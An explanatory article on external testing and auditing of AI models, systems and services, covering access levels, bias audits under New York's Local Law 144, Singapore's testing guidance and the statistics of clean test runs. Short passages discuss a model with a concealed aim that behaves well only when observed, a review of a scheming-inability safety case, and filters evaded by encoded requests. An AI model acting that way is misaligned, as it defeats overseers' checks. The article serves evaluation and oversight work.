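# External testing of AI services and testing of the models inside them

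## Models, systems and services as objects of testing

In external testing of artificial intelligence (AI), people outside a company examine its AI product, or the company itself and the records behind the product. Regulators, customers, journalists, academics and specialist firms all do this. They may want to know, for example, whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network.

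External testers of AI examine different things. Almost everyone who uses an AI model uses it inside a product that also includes written instructions, filters, databases and other software, and the company running the product can change it. An external tester may put questions to the finished product, take measurements inside the model, or read the developer's records of the model's training. Evidence from one of these sources does not automatically hold for the others.

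### Model, system, service

A *model* is a trained network. It consists of an architecture, which specifies the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, and weights, the many learned numbers used in those calculations. An *AI system* is one or more models together with the software around them, such as instructions, filters, a search function and a user interface. A *service* is an AI system as an operator runs it for users at a given time, including the operator's settings and procedures.

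Ordinary usage is much looser. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and the definitions of a model often amounted to little more than "a part of a system". They propose that something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, which in practice means weights. They also include the architecture, because the weights cannot compute anything without it. By this rule, an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) adds to a finished model, is part of the model. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every request), retrieved documents and the temperature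 (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is) are outside it.

Some filters are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the system. A filter that looks for forbidden words has no trained parameters and clearly belongs to the system. But a filter may itself be a trained network, and Sun and colleagues say only that such a filter counts as part of a model in some cases. It is probably more natural to treat it as a second model inside the same system, because it does its own job and works without the first.

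Models, systems and services can be distinguished by what changes when someone replaces a part. New weights make a new model, and therefore a new system and a new service. A new system prompt makes a new system but leaves the model unchanged. If the operator keeps the same software but changes how people use it, for instance by letting it reject applicants without the check a member of staff used to make, only the service changes. Sun and colleagues have no separate term for a service in this sense, but a tester needs one because the operator's procedures also affect what happens to users.

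The distinction between a model and the service built on it has already mattered to regulators and courts. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in Italy over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It held the developers at fault rather than the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

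### A CV-screening service

Suppose a recruitment firm sells a CV-screening service to employers but has no model of its own. It uses a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, from another company (the developer). The firm reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. When an applicant uploads a CV, the firm's software adds the job description and a set of instructions, sends everything to the developer's servers, and gets back a score and a short summary. A recruiter at the employer sees a ranked list and decides whom to interview.

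| Layer | What it does here | Who controls it | Who can change it without telling the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text of the request into a score and summary | Developer | Developer, unless the contract fixes a version |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the model to past CVs and recruiters' ratings | Firm picks the examples; developer runs the training and keeps the result | Firm, by retraining; developer, by retiring the model underneath |
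| System instructions | Say what to reward, what to ignore and how to write the summary | Firm; the developer may add its own | Firm and developer, each for its own text |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the job description and hiring criteria | Employer writes them; firm's search software selects them | Employer, by editing a file; firm, by altering the search |
| Input and output filters | Catch instructions hidden in a CV; strip remarks about health | Developer and firm, each for its own | Developer and firm |
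| Tools | Look up, say, whether a professional licence is valid | Firm connects them; outside companies often run them | Firm, or the outside company |
| Model routing | Sends each request to one of several models, perhaps a cheaper one for short CVs | Developer, firm or both | Whoever runs the router |
| Recruiter | Reads the ranking and decides | Employer | Employer, by telling staff to read only the top ten |

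The filters and instructions have two owners because the "model" the firm buys is already a system. Developers' documentation increasingly reflects this. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7, and that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. In their view, bundling a model with other components does not change the model, and a company that sells the bundle still has a model provider's duties. That seems right as a matter of responsibility, but it is less help to the firm, which cannot see where the developer's model stops and the developer's filters begin.

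Nobody involved in an AI hiring service sees every part of how it is built and used. Suppose applicants who took several years off to raise children rarely get interviews. The model's weights may encode a prejudice from the training text, or somebody at the firm that runs the service may have written "prefer continuous employment" into the instructions. An employer's criteria file could contain the same preference. The scores may also be fair, and the recruiter may be passing over people with gaps. The applicant experiences the same result in each case, but the remedy differs, and so does the party who can apply it.

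The same general fault also looks different at different levels. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, uses the example of hallucination, the confident production of false statements. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. The CV screener might invent a qualification or omit a real one. The measure of success also changes. The guide suggests that evaluators of a hiring tool might put recall first, meaning the share of deserving candidates whom the tool puts forward. They cannot calculate recall for the model alone, because it depends on a particular job and a view of who deserves it.

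### Testing, evaluation and audit

Engineers, AI researchers and regulators use terms such as "evaluation" and "testing" differently. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common vocabulary. *Evaluation* is the broader term and means assessing something against criteria, whether or not anyone runs it. *Testing* means running the model or system on selected cases and comparing its behaviour with what it should do. Someone who reads a firm's system prompt and finds an unlawful criterion has therefore evaluated the service without testing it. The paper also separates verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks it against its users' needs. A CV screener that scores every applicant without seeing names may pass verification but fail validation because its scores are unrelated to how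 well applicants would do the job.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an *audit* as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to stakeholders. The entity can be an organisation, a process or a piece of software. Auditors can compare it with a fixed standard, in a compliance audit, or ask the more open question of what could go wrong, in a risk audit. Where no standard exists, a risk audit is often the only option.

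There is disagreement about how independent an auditor must be. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts auditors into internal teams ("first-party"), contractors ("second-party") and independent outsiders with no contractual tie to the company ("third-party"). Internal teams have the most access but usually publish the least. One exception became public in 2018, when it emerged that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after its own review found discrimination against women. The disputes begin with contractors, and two of the best-known cases concern candidate screening. Outside academics under contract to the screening company pymetrics examined its code and ran it on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the work as a third-party audit, and researchers protested in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the study and that several of its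 employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, required readers of its contractor's report to accept a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings.

The meaning of "third-party" remains unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "third-party" verification of the leading AI companies' safety claims, using deep access to non-public information. Such access normally comes with an agreement, so many of these auditors would count as contractors under the 2022 definition. Brundage and colleagues instead base independence on disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The words *internal*, *contracted* and *independent* avoid this confusion, provided that one also asks who paid and who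 could stop publication.

### Four kinds of access

How much a tester can learn depends heavily on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted the usual terms for describing this access from software security.

- *Black-box access*: the tester can choose inputs, send them and study the outputs, and sees nothing else.
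- *Grey-box access*: the tester also sees some of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
- *White-box access*: the tester can use the weights, the activations and the gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output), and can fine-tune the model. In a variant that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box", the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights.
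- *Outside-the-box access*: the tester sees information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. It can range from a short model card to the full development records.

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access form a scale of increasing access to a model's internals. Outside-the-box access is separate, and a tester may have a lot of it without seeing the weights, or see the weights with little of it.

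An auditor's level of access can also differ between a service and the model inside it. The recruitment firm can give a contracted auditor its code, instructions and logs, which is extensive access to the service. But the auditor still has black-box access to the model, or little better, because the firm has no more than that to give. If the service returns no score for a certain CV, the refusal may come from the model or from one of the developer's filters. Casper and colleagues observe that queries alone do not allow anyone to study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

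### An early division of labour

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Mökander and colleagues proposed a "three-layered approach", with separate audits of the company that develops the model, the model itself, and the applications that others build on it.

A *governance audit* examines the developer's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility, and records evidence about design choices, training data and tests. A *model audit* takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. It should cover at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and how hard it is to extract training data, and include a review of the training data. An *application audit* checks whether a product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended, then assesses the product's effects on people before release and continuously afterwards.

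The access they ask for differs accordingly. Governance auditors need documents, premises and staff. Model auditors need to manipulate the model's parameters and to see the training data. For application audits it is typically enough to send inputs and read outputs. (Readers of the paper should know that it follows an older usage, in which "white-box" covers the company's internal records as well.)

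Mökander and colleagues argue for auditing models as well as the applications through which people come to harm, because some risks are easier to deal with upstream and others appear only in use. For example, a model auditor can find biases in the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and local law, so auditors can judge it only in the application. Mökander and colleagues therefore want each audit to inform the others. The application auditor starts from the model auditor's list of known limitations, logs from live applications go back to the developer for the next redesign, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has some way to incorporate those logs.

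Under this scheme, the CV screener's developer would undergo a governance audit and a model audit, and the recruitment firm would undergo an application audit. This is a sensible start, but it leaves two gaps. First, the developer's own filters, instructions and routing lie between the model and the application. An auditor who tests only the bare weights does not examine them, and the firm's auditor cannot see them. Second, the recruitment firm undergoes no governance audit, because Mökander and colleagues thought such audits too hard to carry out on the many scattered companies that build on models. Yet the firm's procedures determine whether anybody notices when the developer changes something.

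### What to ask of a test

Suppose an employer wants to know whether the screener treats older applicants fairly, and somebody offers to test it. The employer should first ask whether the result would apply to the model, this firm's system, or the service as this employer's recruiters use it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one component as if it settled the risk of the whole system or company. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a finding about the whole as if it settled the risk of one component.

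How much access a test needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between their average predictions for two groups of people. They then had an auditing network estimate each gap with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access to the classifiers' internals. In a second experiment, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or substituted its response to another input, and there access to the internals was decisive. These are simulations on small networks, so the quantities will not transfer to a commercial language model. They suggest, however, that the employer's question about age may require many test CVs more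 than access to the weights, while a suspicion that the developer is misreporting the model's answers would require access to the internals.

Mökander and colleagues left open who must do the testing, listing private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations as candidates. European law now assigns part of the work, and much of the rest depends on which testers the developers agree to give access to.

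## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system around it

AI companies usually test a new model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it, and they train it to refuse harmful requests. Both practices rest on the idea that a model can be safe or unsafe in itself, before anyone has built a service on it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call this idea pervasive and mostly mistaken. If they are right, an outside tester who declares a model safe tells the public very little about the services that use it.

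### The argument from missing context

The essay is mainly about misuse. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what people do with it, and where.
2. A model has only the information in its input. Someone with bad intentions chooses that input and can leave the incriminating part out.
3. Honest and malicious users can therefore send identical requests, and the model has to help both or refuse both.
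4. Refusing both usually costs too much, because most people who ask have good reasons.
5. So nobody can settle most questions of misuse by examining or adjusting the model alone, and the main defences have to be somewhere else.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not state the fourth step separately, but the argument needs it. A developer could make a model useless to email fraudsters by having it refuse to write any email. A correction to the essay shows how much depends on what people lose when a model refuses a whole category of requests. The essay first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to its rule, until a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person in the picture consented. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the exception, but added that many developers block all nude images and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. A rule inside the model can therefore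 work without knowledge of context, as long as people can do without the whole category.

They make exceptions for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is wrong whatever anyone does with it, and for the output of memorised copyrighted text, which they treat in the same way. They also think the argument is weaker for bias, accidents and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the model's input). They accept that studying models makes sense where the worry is that people will rely on bad legal or medical advice.

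Their recommendations follow from the fifth step. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites should stop phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that host models should look for misuse after the fact, since several hundred queries from one account reveal more than any single query. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what attackers can now do. It should not try to establish whether a model can be misused, because any model can be. They also recommend that outsiders lead red teaming, because a developer may not want to build the best attack tool it can and risk discovering a danger it cannot fix.

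### Replies from both directions

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. But it changes the question from where one can judge safety to where one can improve it, and the two places can differ. For example, a tyre maker can improve the rubber without being able to say whether a particular car is safe.

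Published weights are probably the best argument for building safety into the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters, so any protection the developer wants to keep has to be in the weights. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes controls in the training data, in the weights or internal representations, and in guardrails around the deployed model. It recommends using all three together because each can fail in a different way, but a developer that publishes the weights can no longer enforce the guardrails.

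*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) disputes the second step of the argument. An operator can verify its users through their institutions or bank-style identity checks, and so get context that is hard to fake. A virologist at a known laboratory might then get an answer that an anonymous account would not. This eases the dilemma, but does so by putting the safeguard in the service, where Narayanan and Kapoor wanted it.

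Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous machinery look beyond individual components because they treat safety as an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that such a property is simple to describe for a whole system but difficult to describe in terms of its parts. Many accidents happen while every part is working as intended.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies this tradition to AI and calls for "safe use of AI" ahead of "safe AI". It argues that engineers should begin with the system's purpose, which determines which harms are possible and how dependable the system has to be. They should treat the AI inside it as an untrusted black box and have something else check its output while it runs. The checker may be ordinary software that people fully understand, or a different AI. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone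 can make a language model trustworthy from within, since training suppresses bad outputs imperfectly and leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects.

This argument is persuasive for a self-driving car, which contains plenty of conventional engineering, but it gets harder to make as the AI does more of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for general-purpose assistants, even specifying a correct answer is not easy, and the checker will probably be another AI. The CV screener from the previous section lies somewhere in between. A program can't confirm that an applicant deserves a score of 72, but it can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that engineers can already do this sort of probing for bias.

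### Three cases

The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for concerns about the model itself, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" for the traditional assessment of a system in its context of use.

A *phishing email* may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should open the attachment. The malice is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A tester who asks for "a phishing email" and gets a refusal has mostly learned how the model reacts to the word "phishing". Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this case, so long as the attacker uses the model for the text alone. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends out the link has the whole scheme in front of it, and there a refusal would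 mean more. (A careful attacker could of course divide the job between several accounts.)

*Dangerous biological or cyber knowledge* is a more mixed case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of giving no help. The last point is the cost premise again. The others are empirical claims about how much a model adds, and they need to be rechecked for each generation of models. The same goes for their finding from that period that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws.

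Bloomfield and Rushby note that harm of this kind need not involve any failure, since a model that answers every question about viruses correctly is working as intended. The knowledge is in the weights, which are part of every service built on the model, so it is natural to call it a property of the model. The amount of harm depends on who has access, what tools they have, and what defences they face. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that developers' safety frameworks leave out these conditions. By its account, developers measure what a model can do and how tightly they contain it, against standards they set for themselves, but never determine the level of risk to society. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's early-warning tests would also check for dangerous capabilities. Everyone in this debate needs capability tests, but they disagree about how much to conclude from them.

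In the third case, training has left a model with *a concealed aim*, and the model behaves well whenever it appears to be observed. The argument from missing context does not apply here, because it concerns an obedient model with a malicious user, and no information about the user would help in this case. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works better, because one can guard against an untrusted component without knowing what is wrong with it. But the guard has to recognise the harmful act, and if it is a similar model, it may have the same fault.

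The surrounding system matters even for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims against its developer's wishes. Google DeepMind made a "safety case", a structured argument, that its model was unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of that argument. The reviewers lacked a sufficient description of the system the claim covered, so they drew up their own. They wanted to know where knowledge about the deployment might be held, where goals come from, where planning happens and how human and technical controls affect all this. A trained model may know in general what an evaluation looks like and pick up the particulars from its working environment. So the aim can be in the weights while the ability to act on it depends partly on the rest of the system. Finding the aim itself calls for methods that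 look inside the model.

### What people mean by a "safe model"

These cases involve different meanings of "safe", and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

| Meaning | Example | What matters besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a capability | Cannot plan a network intrusion, even with expert prompting | Tools and software that extend what the model can do |
| Lacks a tendency | Does not mark down career gaps | Instructions and inputs that bring the tendency out or suppress it |
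| Refuses reliably | Will not explain how to grow a pathogen, however the user phrases the request | Whether the user can disguise the purpose or split up the task |
| Hides nothing | Behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching | Memory, goals and information that the model receives in use |
| Is accurate enough for a task | Rarely misreads a qualification on a CV | The task, its documents and the cost of a mistake |

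None of these guarantees another. A model that refuses reliably may still have the knowledge it declines to share, and a model with no bad tendencies may be too inaccurate to use in hiring. Lacking a capability is the strongest protection against misuse, because it works no matter who is asking. But a lack of capability is hard to establish, since a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's best performance.

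Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a model's reliable refusals don't show that nobody can misuse it. Their argument is much weaker against claims that a model lacks a capability or hides nothing. Accuracy is a separate question, because a model can only be judged accurate enough for a particular task.

### One model under four sets of instructions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the case for system tests in a formula:

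B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the model's weights, S the scaffolding (prompts, memory, retrieved documents, interface and tools) and C the context of use, including the users, the task and any human oversight. Their example is two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. A test of M alone cannot distinguish the two services. This is close to true by definition, but experiments are needed to show how much S matters in practice.

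The experiment tested three models on 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 requests left out something important. Two coders, who did not know which system prompt had been used, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether the model asked for missing details, whether it let the user steer its approach, and whether it helped the user check the answer. The table gives the average scores for helping the user check the answer on the incomplete requests.

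| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude to the maximum on all 12 requests but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with the plain chatbot prompt, although its differences between prompts could be due to chance. A firm that refined its instructions on one model and then switched to a cheaper one might lose the benefit without noticing.

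The experiment is small, with 12 requests behind each number and no real users. It varied only the system prompt and did not involve filters, tools or memory. It also partly supports the view that safety belongs to the model, because the model determined whether the instructions worked at all. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that evidence from a lower level gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a higher one, which looks wrong insofar as it concerns scores. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with better instructions. A test of the bare model can therefore make the eventual service look worse than it is, as well as better.

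### What a test of the finished service adds

Singapore has published more detailed guidance than most countries on testing finished applications. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Testers choose the relevant risks and set thresholds, run the tests, then analyse the results and decide what to fix. The guide covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. For each risk, testers first test the output of the complete application, with every safeguard in place, and then test components separately to find the cause of any problem. The guide sets no universal pass mark, and it recommends no public benchmark for bias because fairness depends too much on the decision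 being made.

For the CV screener, accuracy means accuracy on the CVs that this firm's customers receive. An average score can mislead. In a hospital application that Singapore's testers examined, a summary of a colonoscopy report could be mostly complete but worthless if it left out the number of polyps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that giving models search access affected their output, and that accuracy scores alone missed significant differences in performance.

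The guide uses two kinds of bias test. A parity test compares results across groups. A perturbation test changes a detail that should not affect the decision, such as the applicant's sex, and counts how often the decision changes. Testers should also vary indirect cues, such as a period of caring for relatives, and combinations of cues. They should read the tool's explanations too, since it may recommend a candidate both before and after the change but give a stereotyped reason in one case.

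If the service has a filter that removes applicants' sex from CVs, testers can give the filter unedited CVs and check its output. They then need to run the whole service again, because a mention of maternity leave may still reveal an applicant's sex. A filter can also block too much. Testers of a chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport measured the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

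A tool's permissions depend on how the firm connected it. The screener might only be able to look up a professional licence, or it might also be able to send an applicant a rejection. *AI Safety* (2026) lists permissions and oversight as possible sources of system-level failure, separately from faults in how the model pursues a goal. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reproduce a system's real tools and filters and compare what an agent reports having done with what it did.

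Human review affects the choice of fairness measure. If recruiters check the recommendations, IMDA suggests comparing recall (the share of suitable candidates whom the tool recommends) across groups, since recruiters can reject the unsuitable ones. If nobody checks, it suggests comparing the share of recommended candidates in each group who are suitable. The same scores may do well on one measure and badly on the other. An employer that tells its staff to stop reviewing the recommendations may therefore need a different test, even though the software is the same.

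### Selection rates and New York's bias-audit law

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for jobs through the CV service, and it shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the *impact ratio*:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias and calls for a closer look. Eight more women on the shortlist would bring their rate to 32% and the ratio to exactly 0.8.

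The recruiters then choose whom to interview. If they pick 100 of the shortlisted men and 80 of the shortlisted women, 20% of each group's applicants get an interview and the ratio rises to 1. If they pick 100 men and 40 women, it falls to 0.5. A test of the software alone would have given 0.75 in both cases.

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires this kind of calculation. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the arithmetic. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool scores candidates rather than selecting them,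 the ratios use the share of each group that scores above the median.

An example in the rule shows why combinations of sex and race matter. Among 2,571 applicants, the tool selected men and women at almost equal rates, with a ratio of 0.979 for women, and the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.84. But the ratio was 0.806 for Black men and 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish its numbers.

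The auditor does not need access to the model, only a list of applicants with their sex, race and result, normally from real use of the tool. This is a considerable strength, since the audit measures what happened to actual people and works for any vendor's product. But a bad ratio does not identify the cause, and the law does not require anyone to find it. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's answers to common questions, the law requires no specific action on the results, although other discrimination law still applies. The law also leaves out age, so the employer who worried about older applicants would learn nothing about them from the required figures.

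The audit may not describe the employer's own service, because several employers can share one audit of their pooled data, and DCWP does not require them to be hiring for the same kind of job. Acceptable average results could therefore hide an employer whose own criteria disadvantage women. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their recruiters use it.

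### Singapore's assurance pilot

Much of the advice in Singapore's guide came from a trial that began in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a medical summariser, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a candidate-screening tool. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop. The organisers did not ask for the test scores, so the pilot provides evidence about how people test applications but little about how safe these ones were.

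The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test cases, which 13 of the 17 teams struggled to do. Only five teams used standard benchmarks. Most ran a few hundred cases, and many spent 50 to 100 hours in total. Confidentiality, privacy or security constraints hindered five projects, sometimes by limiting access to the system prompt or the application itself. Four projects lacked a detailed record of what happened between input and output.

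Such a record can be useful even to testers who never look inside the model. At Changi General Hospital, the application extracted facts from medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The testers first compared its final output with an expert's. They then added a check on the extracted facts and another that ran those facts through the decision tree in the official medical guidelines. With these checks, they could tell whether an error came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines.

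The candidate-screening tool came from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, and scored applicants' answers to interview questions. Its testers invented candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, and then applied the four-fifths rule with New York's law in mind. This is a good way to find out whether sex or race itself affects the tool's scores, but it cannot reveal a disadvantage that arises because real applicants from different groups tend to answer differently. New York's calculation on historical data would detect that disadvantage, but not show whether it came from the tool or from the answers.

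## What a passed test of a service shows about the model inside it

New York's bias audits and Singapore's pilot both examined finished services. A good result for a service is usually weak evidence that the model inside it is good, though the inference is especially tempting when many other products use the same model. A little algebra shows why the evidence is weak.

### Many models can give the same result

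Call the model M, and call everything around it the wrapper: the instructions, filters, retrieved documents and tools. In a simple service, one part of the wrapper (W₁) prepares the user's request x, the model answers, and another part (W₂) checks the answer before the user sees it:

S(x) = W₂(M(W₁(x)))

The tester chooses an input x and sees the service's output S(x), but does not see the model's own input or output. If the wrapper replaced every answer with an apology, any model would pass a test for dangerous answers. If the wrapper did nothing, the tester would be testing the model directly. Most services are somewhere in between, and many pairs of model and wrapper would produce the same test results.

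Suppose the recruitment firm's software deletes employment dates before it sends a CV to the model. Testers who compare applicants with and without career gaps will find no difference. The model may still be biased against gaps, but the test can't detect this because the CVs the model receives don't show them.

The same thing happens with failure rates. Take a class of requests that a service should refuse, such as requests for working malware. Let p be the share of them to which the model gives a forbidden answer, and b the share of those answers that a filter blocks. The service then fails at the rate

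q = p(1 − b)

Model A gives the forbidden answer to 10% of the requests, and a filter blocks 99% of those answers, so its service fails 0.1% of the time (0.10 × 0.01). Model B gives the forbidden answer 0.1% of the time and has no filter, so its service also fails 0.1% of the time. Without the filter, A's service would fail 100 times as often as B's.

| Model gives forbidden answer | Filter blocks | Service fails | Failures per 10,000 requests without the filter |
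|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10% (model A) | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.1% (model B) | No filter | 0.1% | 10 |

Further tests of the service would measure q more precisely, but they can't separate p from b.

The difference between A and B matters whenever someone uses the model without this filter. Another customer of the same developer may have a weaker filter or none. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads model A gets the 10% rate. The filter may also fail if an attacker asks for the answer in a code it can't read. An update might lower its blocking rate from 99% to 90%, which would raise the failure rate of A's service tenfold. And a filter tuned on English conversation may do little when a firm uses the model for something new, such as writing software.

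Testers can separate the two numbers, still with only black-box access, if the developer lets them switch the filter off. Thirty requests to the bare model would have a 96% chance of exposing A at least once, whereas 300 requests to the filtered service would have only a 26% chance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe testing with the filter off and testing a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse requests. They warn that testers who have only the public product may underestimate what the model can do, and that request limits may prevent statistically meaningful results.

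### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

Even for the service itself, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a service fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

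p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, 200,000 uses of the service would produce about 200 failures.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Likewise, in AI testing, if the grading software misses half of the forbidden answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

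Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still get a clean run 59% of the time. These sets are adequate for common faults, because about 300 clean tests bound a failure rate at 1%, but ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

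The bound is much looser for the model inside a filtered service. Since q = p(1 − b), the bound on the model is the bound on the service divided by 1 − b. With a 99% filter, 3,000 clean tests of the service are compatible with a model that gives the forbidden answer up to 10% of the time. After 300 clean tests, about as many as most teams in Singapore's pilot ran, the bound on the model is 100%, so the tests have not ruled out anything about the model.

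The rule also assumes that tests are independent, but test prompts often come in families that share a template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which she notes is approximate, that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how similarly the model responds within one. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 tests count as about 880 and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%. If an expert sends a hundred messages and each depends on the last reply, they count together as one test.

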